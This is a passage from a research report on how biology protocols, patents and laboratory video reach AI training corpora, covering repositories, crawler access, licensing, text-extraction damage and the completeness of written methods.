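PatentsView publishes the classification codes for each patent, so a corpus builder could count biology patents exactly under any definition of biology. Without that count, other figures give a rough upper limit on biology's share. Freilich's collection of chemistry and biology patents, which runs to May 2017, contains 2.2 million grants and applications. Gebhart and Funk's data include 5.7 million US patents granted by the end of 2017. Applications, at about 309,000 a year, would add about 5 million between 2001 and 2017. Chemistry and biology together would then account for about 20% of all grants and applications.

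Biology alone must account for less than 20% of patents, because Freilich's collection includes plastics and other industrial chemistry. If half of the collection were biological, which is only a guess, the share would be about 10%. About 4 billion of Comma's 41.3 billion patent tokens would then come from biological patents, compared with about 8 billion at the 20% limit. These figures assume that biological patents are of average length and passed the filters as often as other patents. They also include all the text in those patents, most of which is background, lists of alternatives and claims rather than methods.

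### Applications, grants and families

The same invention often appears in the patent record several times. Patent offices usually publish the application and, if they approve it, the granted patent. Applicants can't add new material after filing, so the two descriptions are nearly identical, and most of the differences are in the claims. US inventors can also file follow-up applications that reuse an earlier description with new claims. Inventors who want protection abroad file much the same text in other countries. These related documents are called a patent family.

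Patent families account for a lot of the repetition. Yousefiramandi and Cooney started with about 150 million English-language patent documents from around the world and kept only the most recent one in each family, which left about 70 million. They then filtered the text for language and quality and removed near-duplicates, which cut it by another 34%, from 47.8 billion tokens to 31.6 billion. It is unclear how much of that 34% was duplication. The text consisted of abstracts, claims and summaries, so the percentage could differ for complete patents.

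Kandpal and colleagues describe no step for grouping patents into families. They relied on their general deduplication rule, which treats documents as duplicates if more than 90% of their twenty-word runs overlap. In the applications that Suzgun and colleagues measured, claims made up about a tenth of the combined length of the description and claims. If an applicant rewrote every claim but left the description unchanged, the grant would still share about 90% of its text with the application, which is right at the threshold. Most applicants probably change less than that, so the rule should catch many pairs of applications and grants.

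However, small formatting differences could cause the rule to fail. Published US applications number their paragraphs, and grants generally don't. If the numbers survive text extraction, each one changes about twenty runs. In a patent with 100-word paragraphs, that would be about a fifth of all runs, enough to make the rule treat the application and the grant as different documents.

The Common Pile's totals suggest that many pairs of published applications and granted patents survived filtering and deduplication, which together removed about 3.3 million patent documents. Gebhart and Funk's data include 3.2 million US patents granted from 2014 to 2024, most of which would also have a published application. Removing one document from each of those pairs would account for nearly all of the 3.3 million, leaving very few removals for pairs from earlier years, bad scans or very short documents.

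Kandpal and colleagues gave patents a low weight of 0.25 repeats, so there is about a one-in-four chance that a model's training includes any particular patent document. When an invention's application and grant both remain in the corpus, there are two chances to include nearly the same methods, which partly offsets the low weight. These pairs also mean that the 17.0 million documents describe fewer than 17.0 million inventions, possibly several million fewer.

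Web pages can add more copies. Gebhart and Funk note that FineWeb, a popular web corpus, removes duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, so a patent page that Common Crawl saved in ten crawls could appear ten times. A corpus that combines web pages with bulk files could also include the same patent from both. Tang and colleagues dealt with this by deduplicating all of their sources together. In the file listing for LLM360's *TxT360*, the patent folders have names such as "1-1", "2-5" and "101-1000", which probably refer to the number of copies the team found. If so, some patent passages had more than a hundred copies.

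## Protocol repositories, methods journals and laboratory video

Protocol repositories and methods journals, unlike patents, exist mainly to help other scientists repeat a method. They are also much smaller than the patent record. For *BioProBench*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2025) gathered 26,933 biology protocols from six sources, which is the best public count so far. The Common Pile includes 17.0 million patent documents. The sources differ most in how they check instructions. Some accept nearly anything a scientist uploads, and others send each submission to peer reviewers. One of the peer-reviewed sources, JoVE, also films the experiments.

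### protocols.io

Scientists post their own protocols on protocols.io, usually without peer review. The site launched in 2014, and the publisher Springer Nature bought it in 2023. Teytelman, Stoliartchouk and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Protocols.io* that they wanted the site to do for researchers what GitHub does for programmers, who use it to share and revise code.

New protocols start out private. Once authors publish one, they can't edit or withdraw it, but they can add a new version, and the old one stays online. Other users can copy a protocol, change it and publish the result with a link to the original. They can also comment on a whole protocol or on a single step, so hints and corrections build up.

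One method can therefore exist on the site in several slightly different texts. Suppose the first version of a plasmid protocol gives a spin time of one minute, and the second corrects it to ten. A crawler could save both, perhaps without the alert that directs readers of the old version to the new one. Deduplication might remove one of them, but it compares only wording, so it could easily keep the version with the mistake.

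Most entries are short. In *BioPlanner*, O'Donoghue, Shtedritski and colleagues (2023) selected 100 biology protocols from the site, each with a title, a description and step-by-step instructions. These protocols averaged 12.5 steps and 641 tokens, but the site's overall average may be lower because the team had filtered out protocols that were too easy. The detailed description in an average US patent application is about 18 times as long, but nearly all of a protocol is procedure. Steps can also include images and videos, which a plain-text copy omits.

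The site had 800 public protocols in 2016. The press release *Springer Nature helps streamline researcher workflows and boost open sharing* (December 2025) puts the number at more than 23,000. These include computational methods, clinical trial procedures and checklists as well as laboratory biology.

Many more protocols on the site are private, 73,100 according to the publisher's announcement *Springer Nature makes open research easier for authors via simplified protocols offering* (2024). The announcement gives the number of public protocols as 1,700, but this must be a misprint for 17,000, because only the larger number fits the publisher's stated total of 155,000 protocols and methods across all its collections. About four out of five protocols on the site were therefore private in 2024, and a web crawler could not have collected them.

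Staff screen new protocols for spam and pseudoscience, but readers mostly have to judge quality for themselves. Each public protocol has a page of usage metrics to help them assess whether it is likely to work, according to the site's entry in a directory run by ASAPbio, a nonprofit that promotes open publishing in the life sciences. A language model trained only on the steps would lack these metrics and the comments that readers can also consult.

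Some protocols on protocols.io have been peer reviewed. The journal PLOS ONE publishes articles called Lab Protocols, which, according to PLOS guidance for its editors, have only a very short methods section. The steps are in a supporting file, which protocols.io eventually hosts. A corpus that included the article but not the supporting file would have the method's expected results without the instructions.

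Since December 2025, protocols.io has also offered to convert Word and PDF files into its format and to write protocols from a user's prompt. Future crawls may therefore collect instructions that a language model wrote and nobody has tried. The site now automatically translates public protocols into French, Spanish, German, Chinese and Japanese. A multilingual corpus could therefore include the same protocol six times, and deduplication wouldn't catch the copies.

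### Springer Nature's journals and books

*Nature Protocols*, a Springer Nature journal launched in 2006, checks its contents much more thoroughly. Its editors choose or commission each protocol, peer reviewers assess it, and professional editors revise the text.

The same editors managed Protocol Exchange, a free repository where scientists posted protocols directly. It opened in 2006 as the Protocols Network and was renamed in 2010. In *Introducing the new Protocol Exchange site*, the editors compared it to a preprint server because they screened submissions but did not review or edit them. They set it up because scientists used many protocols that would never appear in the journal. *Nature* and a few related journals required authors in certain fields, such as stem cell research, to deposit their protocols there.

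In June 2024 Springer Nature announced that it would close Protocol Exchange to new submissions and move its contents to protocols.io. A corpus that combines crawls from before and after the move could include the same protocol from both sites.

Springer Nature's book series *Methods in Molecular Biology* has been running since 1983. A chapter usually has a short introduction, a list of materials, numbered steps and notes. The notes are often the most useful part for a beginner, because authors use them to explain what can go wrong and how to fix it.

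The series is probably the largest collection of written biology protocols, though Springer Nature doesn't give a separate count for it. In 2024 the publisher's methods search service covered more than 65,000 protocols and methods from this series, *Nature Protocols*, *Nature Methods* and other publications. *Nature Protocols* can account for only a few thousand of these, and *Nature Methods* publishes narrative articles rather than step-by-step instructions. Most of the rest presumably come from the book series, which would make it considerably larger than the public part of protocols.io.

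Other publishers have similar collections, including Cell Press's open-access journal *STAR Protocols* and Wiley's *Current Protocols*, which began as a loose-leaf laboratory manual that subscribers updated with new pages.

### Bio-protocol

A group of postdoctoral researchers at Stanford launched Bio-protocol in 2011. According to its *About Us* page, the methods sections of research papers are often too brief for readers to repeat an experiment without extensive troubleshooting. Bio-protocol LLC, a California company, publishes the journal, which was free for authors until it introduced a publication fee in March 2023. Most of its editors and reviewers are postdocs, junior faculty and staff scientists, who still do experiments and are likely to notice a missing step.

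Bio-protocol's *Aims & Scope* sets out three basic criteria for a protocol. It must be valuable to other life scientists. Its authors must have validated it, either by using it in a research article or by supplying data. Published papers must not already describe the method in enough detail for "novices with only limited supervision" to carry it out properly.

The last criterion means the journal specifically looks for details that research papers omit. Its intended reader is a novice, like the person AI developers worry about, but is probably a new graduate student with a working laboratory and colleagues nearby.

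The validation rule requires that somebody has carried out the method, so it excludes the equivalent of a patent's prophetic examples. This is an advantage over patents as training data. But validation shows only that the method worked for its authors, and an outsider following the text might still fail.

Bio-protocol has published about 5,000 protocols from more than 15,000 scientists, according to a profile from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE). Several journals, including *eLife* and the *Science* family, recommend that their authors send detailed protocols to it. A method can therefore appear twice, briefly in the original paper and at length in Bio-protocol.

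### JoVE

JoVE, short for the *Journal of Visualized Experiments*, publishes filmed methods. It was founded in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 2006 and published its first six articles there, according to its tenth-anniversary post (JoVE, 2017). Scientists submit a written manuscript, and JoVE sends a videographer and produces the film. Peer reviewers assess the articles. Each article combines a video with a written protocol, so a text corpus can include the method but not the film.

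JoVE advertises more than 30,000 videos and 1,800 university and company users on its homepage, *Peer Reviewed Video Platform for Scientific Research and Education*. The video count is a poor measure of how many laboratory methods JoVE holds, because it includes teaching videos on general science concepts, and the company now also covers accounting and marketing. The 8,947 protocols that Liu and colleagues collected from JoVE are probably a better measure.

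The table compares the main sources. Its last column gives the number of protocols from each in BioProCorpus, the collection that Liu and colleagues built.

| Source | Started | Publisher | Checks before publication | Protocols in BioProCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| protocols.io | 2014 | Springer Nature | Basic screening | 9,585 |
| JoVE | 2006 | JoVE | Peer review | 8,947 |
| Bio-protocol | 2011 | Bio-protocol LLC | Peer review | 4,159 |
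| *Nature Protocols* | 2006 | Springer Nature | Peer review and professional editing | 2,829 |
| Protocol Exchange | 2006 | Springer Nature | Basic screening | 1,242 |
| *Methods in Molecular Biology* | 1983 | Springer Nature | Peer review | None |

### What BioProCorpus contains

BioProCorpus also includes 170 protocols from a single research group, the Morimoto Lab. These seven numbers, one of which is zero, add up to 26,932, one fewer than the total Liu and colleagues report. Liu's team built the collection to test and improve how language models handle biological procedures.

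About 60% of the protocols come from peer-reviewed sources. For each protocol, the team recorded the title, web address, keywords, abstract and steps. They removed duplicates and leftover web code, then used indentation and symbols to match sub-steps to their steps, a structure that ordinary text extraction can lose.

Cell biology and cell culture make up the largest share of the protocols, at 12.8%, followed by imaging (11.3%), general molecular biology techniques (10.0%), neuroscience (9.2%), and microbiology and virology (9.1%). Biochemical analysis, genomics, work with model organisms, and immunology each account for between 6% and 9%, plant science for 5%, synthetic biology for 2.2%, and toxicology for 0.7%. These percentages exclude 364 protocols missing from the breakdown.

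Microbiology and virology presumably contain much of the dual-use material in such a collection. But the category also includes routine tasks such as growing harmless bacteria and counting colonies, so its 9.1% share is not an estimate of how much of the collection is dual-use.

BioProCorpus may contain only about a quarter of published protocols. It leaves out *Methods in Molecular Biology*, *STAR Protocols* and *Current Protocols*, and it has fewer than half as many protocols from protocols.io as that site had made public by the end of 2025. The estimate of a quarter is based on a total of about 102,000, which is the sum of 65,000 items in Springer Nature's search service, 23,000 on protocols.io, 5,000 in Bio-protocol and 8,947 from JoVE. The total is rough because some of those items are narrative articles or unrelated to biology, and it omits the Cell Press and Wiley collections.

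### What video adds

Even a careful written protocol leaves out details its author considers obvious. *ProBio* (Cui, Gong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from cell culture, where an experiment can fail because someone didn't invert the medium correctly after adding yeast. Written protocols often don't mention correct inversion because laboratories regard it as standard practice.

Cui and colleagues encountered this problem when they built a dataset of filmed laboratory work. Many of the protocols they took from leading journals and conferences gave only high-level instructions, so they asked experienced researchers to fill in the practical details. They then chose 13 common molecular biology experiments and had researchers perform them in a laboratory with ten cameras. Eight cameras filmed the benches and instruments from above, and two near the main work area captured hand movements.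 The team recorded more than 700 hours and kept 180.6 after cutting idle time and unrelated activity, such as chatting and texting.

Their labels show how many steps a short instruction can leave out. One experiment is making an agarose gel, the slab of jelly biologists use to sort DNA by size. The dataset calls it "Glue Production", presumably a mistranslation. Under that heading is the instruction to heat the agarose, which is divided into opening the water bath, putting the agarose in, shaking it and taking it out. An experienced biologist needs only the heading, but someone who has never made a gel may need all of this detail, and would also benefit from seeing how hard to shake the flask and what properly melted agarose looks like.

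Video can also fail to show which solution a researcher is using, because most liquids in a molecular biology laboratory are clear, and so are most of the containers. In one pair of clips, one researcher is adding a buffer and another is adding purified water, and the two actions look much the same. A viewer without the written protocol might be able to copy every movement and still not know which liquid to use. The team had to attach 40,443 labels to the close-up footage to record which solution was in each tube or pipette.

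The sequence of actions in a laboratory video is often distinctive enough to identify the procedure. Of 79 detailed procedures, Cui and colleagues rated 52 as easy to tell apart from others, 19 as intermediate and 8 as hard. The video models they tested in 2023 were much worse than people at recognizing the actions. Current models are probably better, but no model can visually distinguish two clear liquids that look identical.

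### What a transcript loses

A model trained only on text can learn from a video through its transcript, which records only the speech. Suppose a demonstrator is purifying plasmids and says, "Now add two hundred of this, and mix it gently, like so, until it looks like that." A viewer can see the label on the bottle, the volume on the pipette, the slow tilt of the tube and the cloudy liquid turning clear. The transcript omits the unit, the name of the reagent, the mixing motion and the change that shows when to stop.

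Quantities are especially easy to lose in a transcript. A demonstrator may set the pipette without saying the volume, and a centrifuge's speed may appear only on its display. Timing can be lost too, because filmmakers usually cut a 30-minute wait to a few seconds. Unless the narrator or an on-screen caption mentions the wait, even a viewer won't know about it, and the caption won't be in the transcript.

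Speech recognition can introduce further errors. Software might write "palette" for "pellet", the clump of material at the bottom of a tube after a spin. This error is harmless because a reader can guess the right word from context, and a language model probably can too. Confusing "fifteen" with "fifty" is worse, since both may be plausible. Mistaking "microliters" for "milliliters" changes a volume by a factor of a thousand. Software can also easily garble the names of enzymes and commercial kits, and a wrong name may lead the reader to a different product.

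The evidence that text from laboratory videos is incomplete or inaccurate is mostly indirect. Cui and colleagues note that many large datasets of instructional video take their text from subtitles or online encyclopedias, and that correcting insufficient or inaccurate descriptions takes a lot of human work. Those datasets mainly show everyday tasks such as cooking. Laboratory speech has more technical words and numbers, so its transcripts could easily be worse, but a proper test would compare transcripts of laboratory videos with the written protocols for the same experiments.

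JoVE's articles would suit that test because each comes with a written protocol. For the same reason, a corpus builder who has the article gains little from a transcript of its video. Liu and colleagues used the text from JoVE and acknowledge that their collection leaves out images and video. Transcripts matter more for informal recordings, such as a demonstration that a laboratory uploads for its students, which may have no written version. Those recordings may also include advice that a formal protocol would leave out, such as which step beginners usually get wrong.

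### Screening and biosecurity policies

Some publishers check submissions for dangerous material. The editors of Protocol Exchange screened protocols for anything that might pose "a health or biosecurity risk", but did not review them for quality. The protocols.io *Code of Conduct* states that the site screens all new protocols for content that may pose a health risk. Its moderators make the final decision on what is appropriate, and can remove a protocol or close the account of a user who repeatedly breaks the rules.

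The protocols.io code doesn't mention biosecurity or define a health risk. The phrase could refer equally to a dangerous microbiology method or a quack remedy, especially since it comes right after "pseudoscience" in the code's list. The moderators may apply a stricter standard than the code describes.

Springer, the Springer Nature imprint that publishes *Methods in Molecular Biology*, has a more detailed manuscript policy called *Dual Use Research of Concern*. Editors may ask outside experts for advice or arrange a peer review specifically to assess the risk of misuse. Springer declines to publish a manuscript if that risk outweighs the benefits, and it can correct, retract or remove published work. Authors must report any official dual-use approval for their study and, if the material could cause harm outside the laboratory, explain how they contained it.

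Under the policy, Springer expects to turn down an otherwise acceptable paper for these reasons "only very rarely", because many scientists believe that openness helps society notice threats and defend against them. Springer will therefore knowingly publish some dual-use methods. An AI developer could reasonably exclude the same methods from a training corpus, since scientists could still read the published papers.

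Publishers also use "misuse" in a milder sense. Emery (2025), in *Supporting open science practices*, a Springer Nature blog post, warns that openly available protocols may be misused "if taken out of context or insufficiently explained". Emery seems to mean that scientists may apply a method badly, which more detail would help prevent, but more detail could increase the risk from dual-use methods.

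Removing a protocol after publication may not remove every copy. In 2016 Teytelman and colleagues reported that the nonprofit Center for Open Science mirrored all public content from protocols.io and that anyone could export a protocol as a file. A web crawl made before moderators took down a page could also still include it, as could any training corpus built from that crawl.

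## How crawlers and dataset builders reach protocols and video

A protocol can enter a training corpus when a crawler saves its page or when a dataset builder takes it from a collection such as PubMed Central. Publishers have some control over crawlers on their own websites but much less over copies held elsewhere. Patents present few of these access problems because anyone can download them in bulk.

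### Links, paywalls and scripts

Crawlers follow links, so they can miss a protocol that readers reach only through a search box. Many sites therefore publish a sitemap, a list of pages for crawlers to visit. Even when a crawler finds the page, a paywall can hide the protocol's steps, as with Joly's chapter on plasmid purification.

Some pages load nearly empty, and a script in the reader's browser then fetches the text. A crawler that doesn't run scripts saves such a page without the protocol, perhaps with a message asking the reader to turn on JavaScript. Kandpal and colleagues discarded web pages that mentioned JavaScript or contained curly braces, which are often leftover code. This removes many empty pages but could also remove a good protocol that contains a stray line of code.

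Other sites try to recognize and block automated visitors. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) tested 10,000 websites with four browser configurations. Depending on the configuration, 7% to 15% of the sites gave a "soft block", which generally means that the site responds but withholds its normal content. Bot detection caused 82% of these blocks. The blocks depended on which company delivered the site's pages rather than on how popular the site was, so a methods journal could disappear from web crawls even if its editors never chose to block crawlers.

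### robots.txt and AI crawlers

Site owners can ask crawlers to stay away through robots.txt, a text file that names crawlers and lists the pages each should not visit. OpenAI's crawler for training data is GPTBot, and Common Crawl's is CCBot. Compliance is voluntary. Common Crawl complies, and *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites research finding that the major AI crawlers generally do too. It also cites a study that found only moderate compliance among AI bots, partly because some falsely identify themselves as a different crawler.

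Between April 2023 and April 2024, robots.txt limits on AI crawlers grew from almost nothing to cover more than 5% of the tokens in major training corpora, according to an audit described in *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for licensing web content. They covered more than a quarter of the tokens from the most actively maintained sites. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that by August and September 2025, 25.2% of the thousand most popular websites fully blocked GPTBot. Among the top million, 10.6% did, while only 4.0% blocked Google's search crawler.

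The newest figures are much lower because they include ordinary websites. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) checked 3.4 million working sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026. The share that opted out of AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Popular sites opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as the rest.

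Even these figures are probably too low, because Lawenda took the lists of sites from Common Crawl, which seldom records a site that blocks its crawler. In a random sample of all registered Slovak domains, 4.30% of working sites opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Slovak list from Common Crawl.

For protocols, the share of websites that opt out matters less than what a few publishers do. One line in the robots.txt file of protocols.io could keep crawlers away from more than 23,000 protocols. A laboratory that posts methods on its own small site has probably not restricted crawlers. If it has, the restriction may be a default set by its website platform or hosting company. Such defaults produced between 15% and 78% of the opt-outs on Lawenda's five lists.

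An AI company may still get pages from a site that blocks its crawler. If a site blocks OpenAI's GPTBot but not Common Crawl's CCBot, Common Crawl can still save its pages, and OpenAI or anyone else can download them from Common Crawl. Among sites that opted out by naming crawlers, the share that also blocked CCBot ranged across countries from 18% in Hungary to 53% in Poland. Some sites instead use Content Signals, a newer addition to robots.txt that can permit search but refuse AI training. A crawler may still save these pages, and the corpus builder then has to leave them out.

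Some AI crawlers are blocked at the network level, which doesn't appear in robots.txt. Cloudflare, which routes over 16% of global internet traffic, introduced controls on AI crawlers in July 2025. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) describes them as blocking by default, whereas Lawenda reports that Cloudflare asks the owners of new domains whether they want to block. Either way, studies based only on robots.txt undercount the sites that AI crawlers can't reach. *Towards an Agent-First Web* also reports that between July 2025 and January 2026, nearly seven times as many websites actively blocked AI crawlers as blocked search crawlers.

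### Terms of service and AI policies

Many publishers also restrict copying in their terms of service, which crawlers don't normally read. Bio-protocol's *Terms of Service* prohibit robots, scrapers, "automated data mining tools" and systematic retrieval of content. Individuals may download articles only for personal, non-commercial use. The terms do not mention AI training.

It is hard to tell how common such terms are. According to *terms.txt*, they covered 45% of C4 and often contradicted the same site's robots.txt. Lawenda found relevant terms on fewer than 0.1% of sites in each of the five countries. The two figures are not directly comparable because Lawenda counted websites, most of them small, and looked only for terms that refused text mining or AI training. The 45% is a share of a corpus to which large, professionally run sites contribute more text, and probably includes more general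 restrictions.

protocols.io has a separate AI policy in *llms.txt*, a file intended for AI systems and their developers. The policy allows crawling, indexing and retrieval, in which an AI system looks up a protocol while answering a question. It prohibits any use of the content to train or improve models, including pretraining. Because crawling is allowed, a public protocol can still end up in a crawl archive, and the training ban works only if the people who build corpora from that archive know about it and follow it.

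The policy appears to be fairly new. Yi, Lim and Yoon (2024) wrote in *ProtoMed-LLM* that protocols.io had more than 15,000 public protocols and "no limitations regarding the use of LLMs", while many other sites prohibited using their protocols with any AI tool.

The legal force of the website's policy is uncertain. Public protocols on the site may carry Creative Commons licenses, which let other people reuse a work on stated conditions. According to the policy, these licenses do not permit machine learning unless they explicitly mention it. Kandpal and colleagues read open licenses more broadly because most of them grant rights in all media and formats, including ones not yet invented. They concede that an author who chose such a license may never have considered AI training. Dataset builders who follow the license could therefore include Sanchez-Temprano's plasmid protocol, which anyone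 may copy, but those who follow the website's policy could not.

Lawenda explains that European Union law lets developers mine text they can lawfully access unless the rightholder has reserved that use "by machine-readable means". The rightholder for a protocol may be the scientist who wrote it, and it is unclear whether a website can reserve the rights on that scientist's behalf. It is also unclear whether a few English sentences in a text file legally count as machine-readable.

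### Which sources are open

Here a source is open if anyone can read the steps and the license allows reuse. It is partly open if the steps are free to read but the publisher restricts what people or programs may do with them. It is closed if readers need a subscription, a purchase or an account.

| Source | Who can read the steps | Rules on reuse | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| protocols.io, public protocols | Anyone | Crawling and retrieval allowed, training prohibited | Partly open |
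| protocols.io, private protocols | Authorized users | All use by AI systems prohibited | Closed |
| Bio-protocol's website | Anyone | Crawlers and most commercial use prohibited | Partly open |
| *STAR Protocols* | Anyone | Depends on each article's license | Open or partly open |
| *Nature Protocols*, JoVE, *Current Protocols*, *Methods in Molecular Biology* | Mainly subscribers or buyers | Some individual items have open licenses | Mostly closed |
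| PubMed Central, openly licensed articles | Anyone | Depends on each article's license | Open |
| YouTube videos under CC BY | Anyone | Reuse allowed with credit | Open |
| Other public YouTube videos | Anyone | No general permission to reuse | Partly open |

The most carefully checked collections, including *Nature Protocols* and *Methods in Molecular Biology*, are mostly behind paywalls. A corpus built only from free pages would therefore contain a larger share of unreviewed protocols.

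### How licenses change what a corpus includes

Most large web corpora include text regardless of its license. Some of these corpora are themselves openly licensed, but Kandpal and colleagues point out that that license doesn't extend to the individual documents, whose authors keep their copyright.

The Common Pile, a training corpus, accepts only text that is in the public domain or under an open license such as CC BY, which allows any use as long as the author gets credit. It excludes text under licenses that prohibit commercial use or altered versions. If two laboratories post equally good instructions for alkaline lysis, one under CC BY and the other under the non-commercial CC BY-NC, only the first can be included. A method's quality and potential for misuse don't affect whether it meets the licensing rule.

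The team could check each research paper's license in its catalog record. Licenses on web pages were harder to verify. The team searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for pages with a Creative Commons marker, but many matches were wrong. For example, a page might credit one CC BY photograph while the text around it had no license. The team therefore manually checked the 1,000 domains with the most text and kept the 537 where an open license covered all the text.

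This check favors large sites with a single license. A laboratory's own website could have CC BY protocols but be too small to make the list of 1,000. A repository that lets each author choose a license could fail because some authors chose a restrictive one. Many sites also show their license as an image, which text-searching software usually misses.

License restrictions affect research datasets too. Liu and colleagues turned the protocols in BioProCorpus into 556,171 exercises for language models, such as putting shuffled steps back in order. They released the 380,697 (68%) that came from publicly licensed sources. The share of protocols with such licenses may differ, because some protocols produced more exercises than others.

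### Copies and official interfaces

Restrictions on a publisher's website do not apply to copies on other sites. PubMed Central is probably the most important source of copies for biology. *Bio-protocol* and *STAR Protocols* both have articles there, so a corpus builder can get some of *Bio-protocol*'s methods without sending a crawler to its website. A license that bars commercial use still applies to the copy.

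PubMed Central has long restricted bulk copying. Its *Copyright Notice*, as archived in 2012, limited automated downloading to two official services and warned that license terms differed between articles. In 2024, Kandpal and colleagues collected about 4.1 million openly licensed articles from the archive and kept 3.8 million after filtering. They also took 6.3 million openly licensed papers from peS2o, which draws on a wider range of journals. About 1.5 million of those were in biology and 2.4 million in medicine, with some in both.

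protocols.io has an official interface that supplies protocols as labeled data, with the steps, materials and warnings in separate fields. This avoids most of the damage that text extraction causes on its web pages. The site also offers a connector that lets AI assistants read public protocols, as well as the user's own private ones if the user signs in. A model can therefore use a protocol in an answer even if its developer removed every copy from the training data.

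Crawlers can also reach protocols through mirrors, such as the copy of protocols.io that the Center for Open Science kept in 2016. A mirror has its own robots.txt, which may allow crawlers that the original site blocks.

Research datasets can also bring protocols into a corpus, sometimes in altered form. Yi and colleagues took 300 protocols from protocols.io, averaging 812 tokens and about 15 steps, and paired each with a version that a language model had rewritten as simple computer-style commands. Liu's team inserted mistakes into protocols to test whether models could find them. In a plasmid protocol, for example, a five-minute wait might be changed to fifty minutes.

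The full set of exercises includes about 158,000 on errors and 79,000 on the order of steps. They come with correct answers, so they make good training material when the questions and answers stay together. If a crawler saved only the questions, or a filter removed the answers, a model would train on deliberately wrong instructions.

### YouTube transcripts

Many laboratories post demonstrations on YouTube. A text crawler that saves the page is likely to get only the title and description, because the speech is in the video. A corpus builder who wants the speech must get or make a transcript.

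The Common Pile includes the largest openly documented set of such transcripts among the corpora discussed here. YouTube lets people upload videos under CC BY, but some uploaders apply that license to other people's work without permission. To avoid this, Kandpal and colleagues hand-picked more than 2,000 channels that publish original, openly licensed videos containing speech. They used the speech recognition model Whisper to transcribe over 1.1 million videos, totaling more than 470,000 hours.

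This huge amount of video yielded a modest amount of text. After filtering, about 998,000 transcripts remained, with 4.7 billion tokens. The team trained its model, Comma, on them once. They made up 0.47% of the training mixture and were not used in the cool-down.

The collection includes lectures, tutorials, reviews, speeches and video diaries. The team reports no separate figure for laboratory demonstrations, but they are probably a small fraction, since few YouTube channels are about laboratory work. A demonstration would be excluded if it was under YouTube's standard license or on a channel the team hadn't selected.

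### What text extraction loses

How much of a protocol's structure survives also depends on its source, so the same methods article could arrive in good condition from one source and badly damaged from another. PubMed Central stores articles in a format that labels lists and tables, and Kandpal and colleagues converted these files with a program that can usually preserve both. The peS2o papers came from PDFs, which often record only where words sit on the page, so software has to work out which text belongs to a list or table. For web pages, the team used resiliparse, which can merge table columns.

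Flattening nested steps can change what the instructions mean. Suppose a plasmid protocol has the step "If the liquid is still cloudy", with an indented sub-step, "Spin for five more minutes". The next main step is "Move the liquid to a new tube". Without the indentation, a reader can't tell whether to move the liquid in every case or only if it was cloudy. An experienced biologist would know, and a model might learn the right answer from other protocols for the same technique, but a rare method may have no other protocols.

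Extraction software can corrupt a table in ways that are harder to notice than a missing table. For example, a buffer recipe might have a row for each ingredient and a column for each of three buffers, with a blank wherever a buffer doesn't contain that ingredient. If the software drops the blanks, the remaining numbers move to the left, and a concentration meant for the third buffer can appear under the second.

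Privacy filters may also remove details. Kandpal and colleagues automatically replaced email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses with placeholders in most of their sources, including PubMed Central and the YouTube transcripts. A supplier's catalog number can look like a phone number, so the filter could delete the only information that identifies a reagent. They give no count of such mistakes.

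## How complete the written methods are

Even an undamaged copy of a method may lack details that its author left out. Here a method counts as complete if a reader could carry it out without looking up or guessing anything important.

### What a complete method contains

Transformation is the standard way to get a plasmid into *E. coli*, and students often practice it on a harmless laboratory strain called DH5α. They mix the plasmid with specially prepared bacteria on ice, warm the tube briefly so that the DNA enters the cells, and let the bacteria recover in broth. They then spread the bacteria on a plate containing an antibiotic. The plasmid carries a resistance gene for that antibiotic, so only bacteria that took up the plasmid grow into colonies.

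Complete instructions would name the materials, including the strain and the antibiotic, and give the quantities. They would list the steps in order and state the conditions, such as the temperature and length of the warm step. They would also include checkpoints, which are signs that the work is going well, such as cells that have thawed but are still cold. They would describe the expected result, perhaps a few hundred colonies by the next morning, and give troubleshooting advice in case the plate is empty.

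*A guideline for reporting experimental protocols in life sciences* (Giraldo, Garcia and Corcho, 2018) has a longer checklist of 17 items, based on 530 protocols, nine journals' instructions to authors, and workshops with working biologists. The biologists objected to phrases like "room temperature", which the checklist defines as 15°C to 25°C. They also wanted protocols to list disposable supplies, which none of the nine journals asked for. A beginner who doesn't know to use filtered pipette tips, for example, can contaminate the samples.

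### One technique in four kinds of document

The scores below are illustrative estimates of how each kind of document usually presents transformation, not measurements from a sample. A component scores 2 if the document covers it fully, 1 if partly and 0 if not at all.

| Component | Patent example | Methods section | Repository protocol | Video transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
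| Quantities | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Conditions | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Order | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Checkpoints | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected results | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Troubleshooting | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total out of 14 | 4 | 2 | 11 | 8 |

The patent example might be a single sentence reporting that the inventor put the plasmid into DH5α by heat shock at 42°C and collected colonies resistant to ampicillin. The methods section might be even shorter, with a reference to the manufacturer's instructions instead of the temperature. The transcript has the steps in the right order because the demonstrator describes them as they happen, but it omits anything the demonstrator shows without saying.

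Repository protocols often lack advice on what to do when something goes wrong. Giraldo and colleagues found troubleshooting advice in only one of 12 protocols from *Plant Methods* (8%) and one of 7 from *BioTechniques* (14%). The author instructions they reviewed for Bio-protocol did not mention troubleshooting, even though novices are meant to be able to follow its methods.

Patents and papers score badly here partly because transformation is usually a minor step toward another goal. A patent on a better way to transform bacteria would have to meet the enablement requirement for that method, and its examples might score 9 or 10. O'Donoghue and colleagues point out that authors can correctly describe the same technique in one line or in several paragraphs.

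### Repeating experiments from published papers

The best-known evidence of missing detail comes from the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which tried to repeat experiments from influential cancer papers published between 2010 and 2012. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the team chose 193 experiments from 53 papers and could not design a complete protocol for any of the experiments from the paper and its supplements alone.

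The gaps varied a lot in size. About half of the experiments (94) needed "few" or "some" clarifications from the original authors, 60 needed "moderate" ones, and 39 needed "strong" or "extreme" ones. One of the better descriptions lacked catalog numbers, some machine settings, and the density of the cells when the researchers added DNA. One of the worst also lacked the number of cells the researchers injected into each mouse and the days they took measurements.

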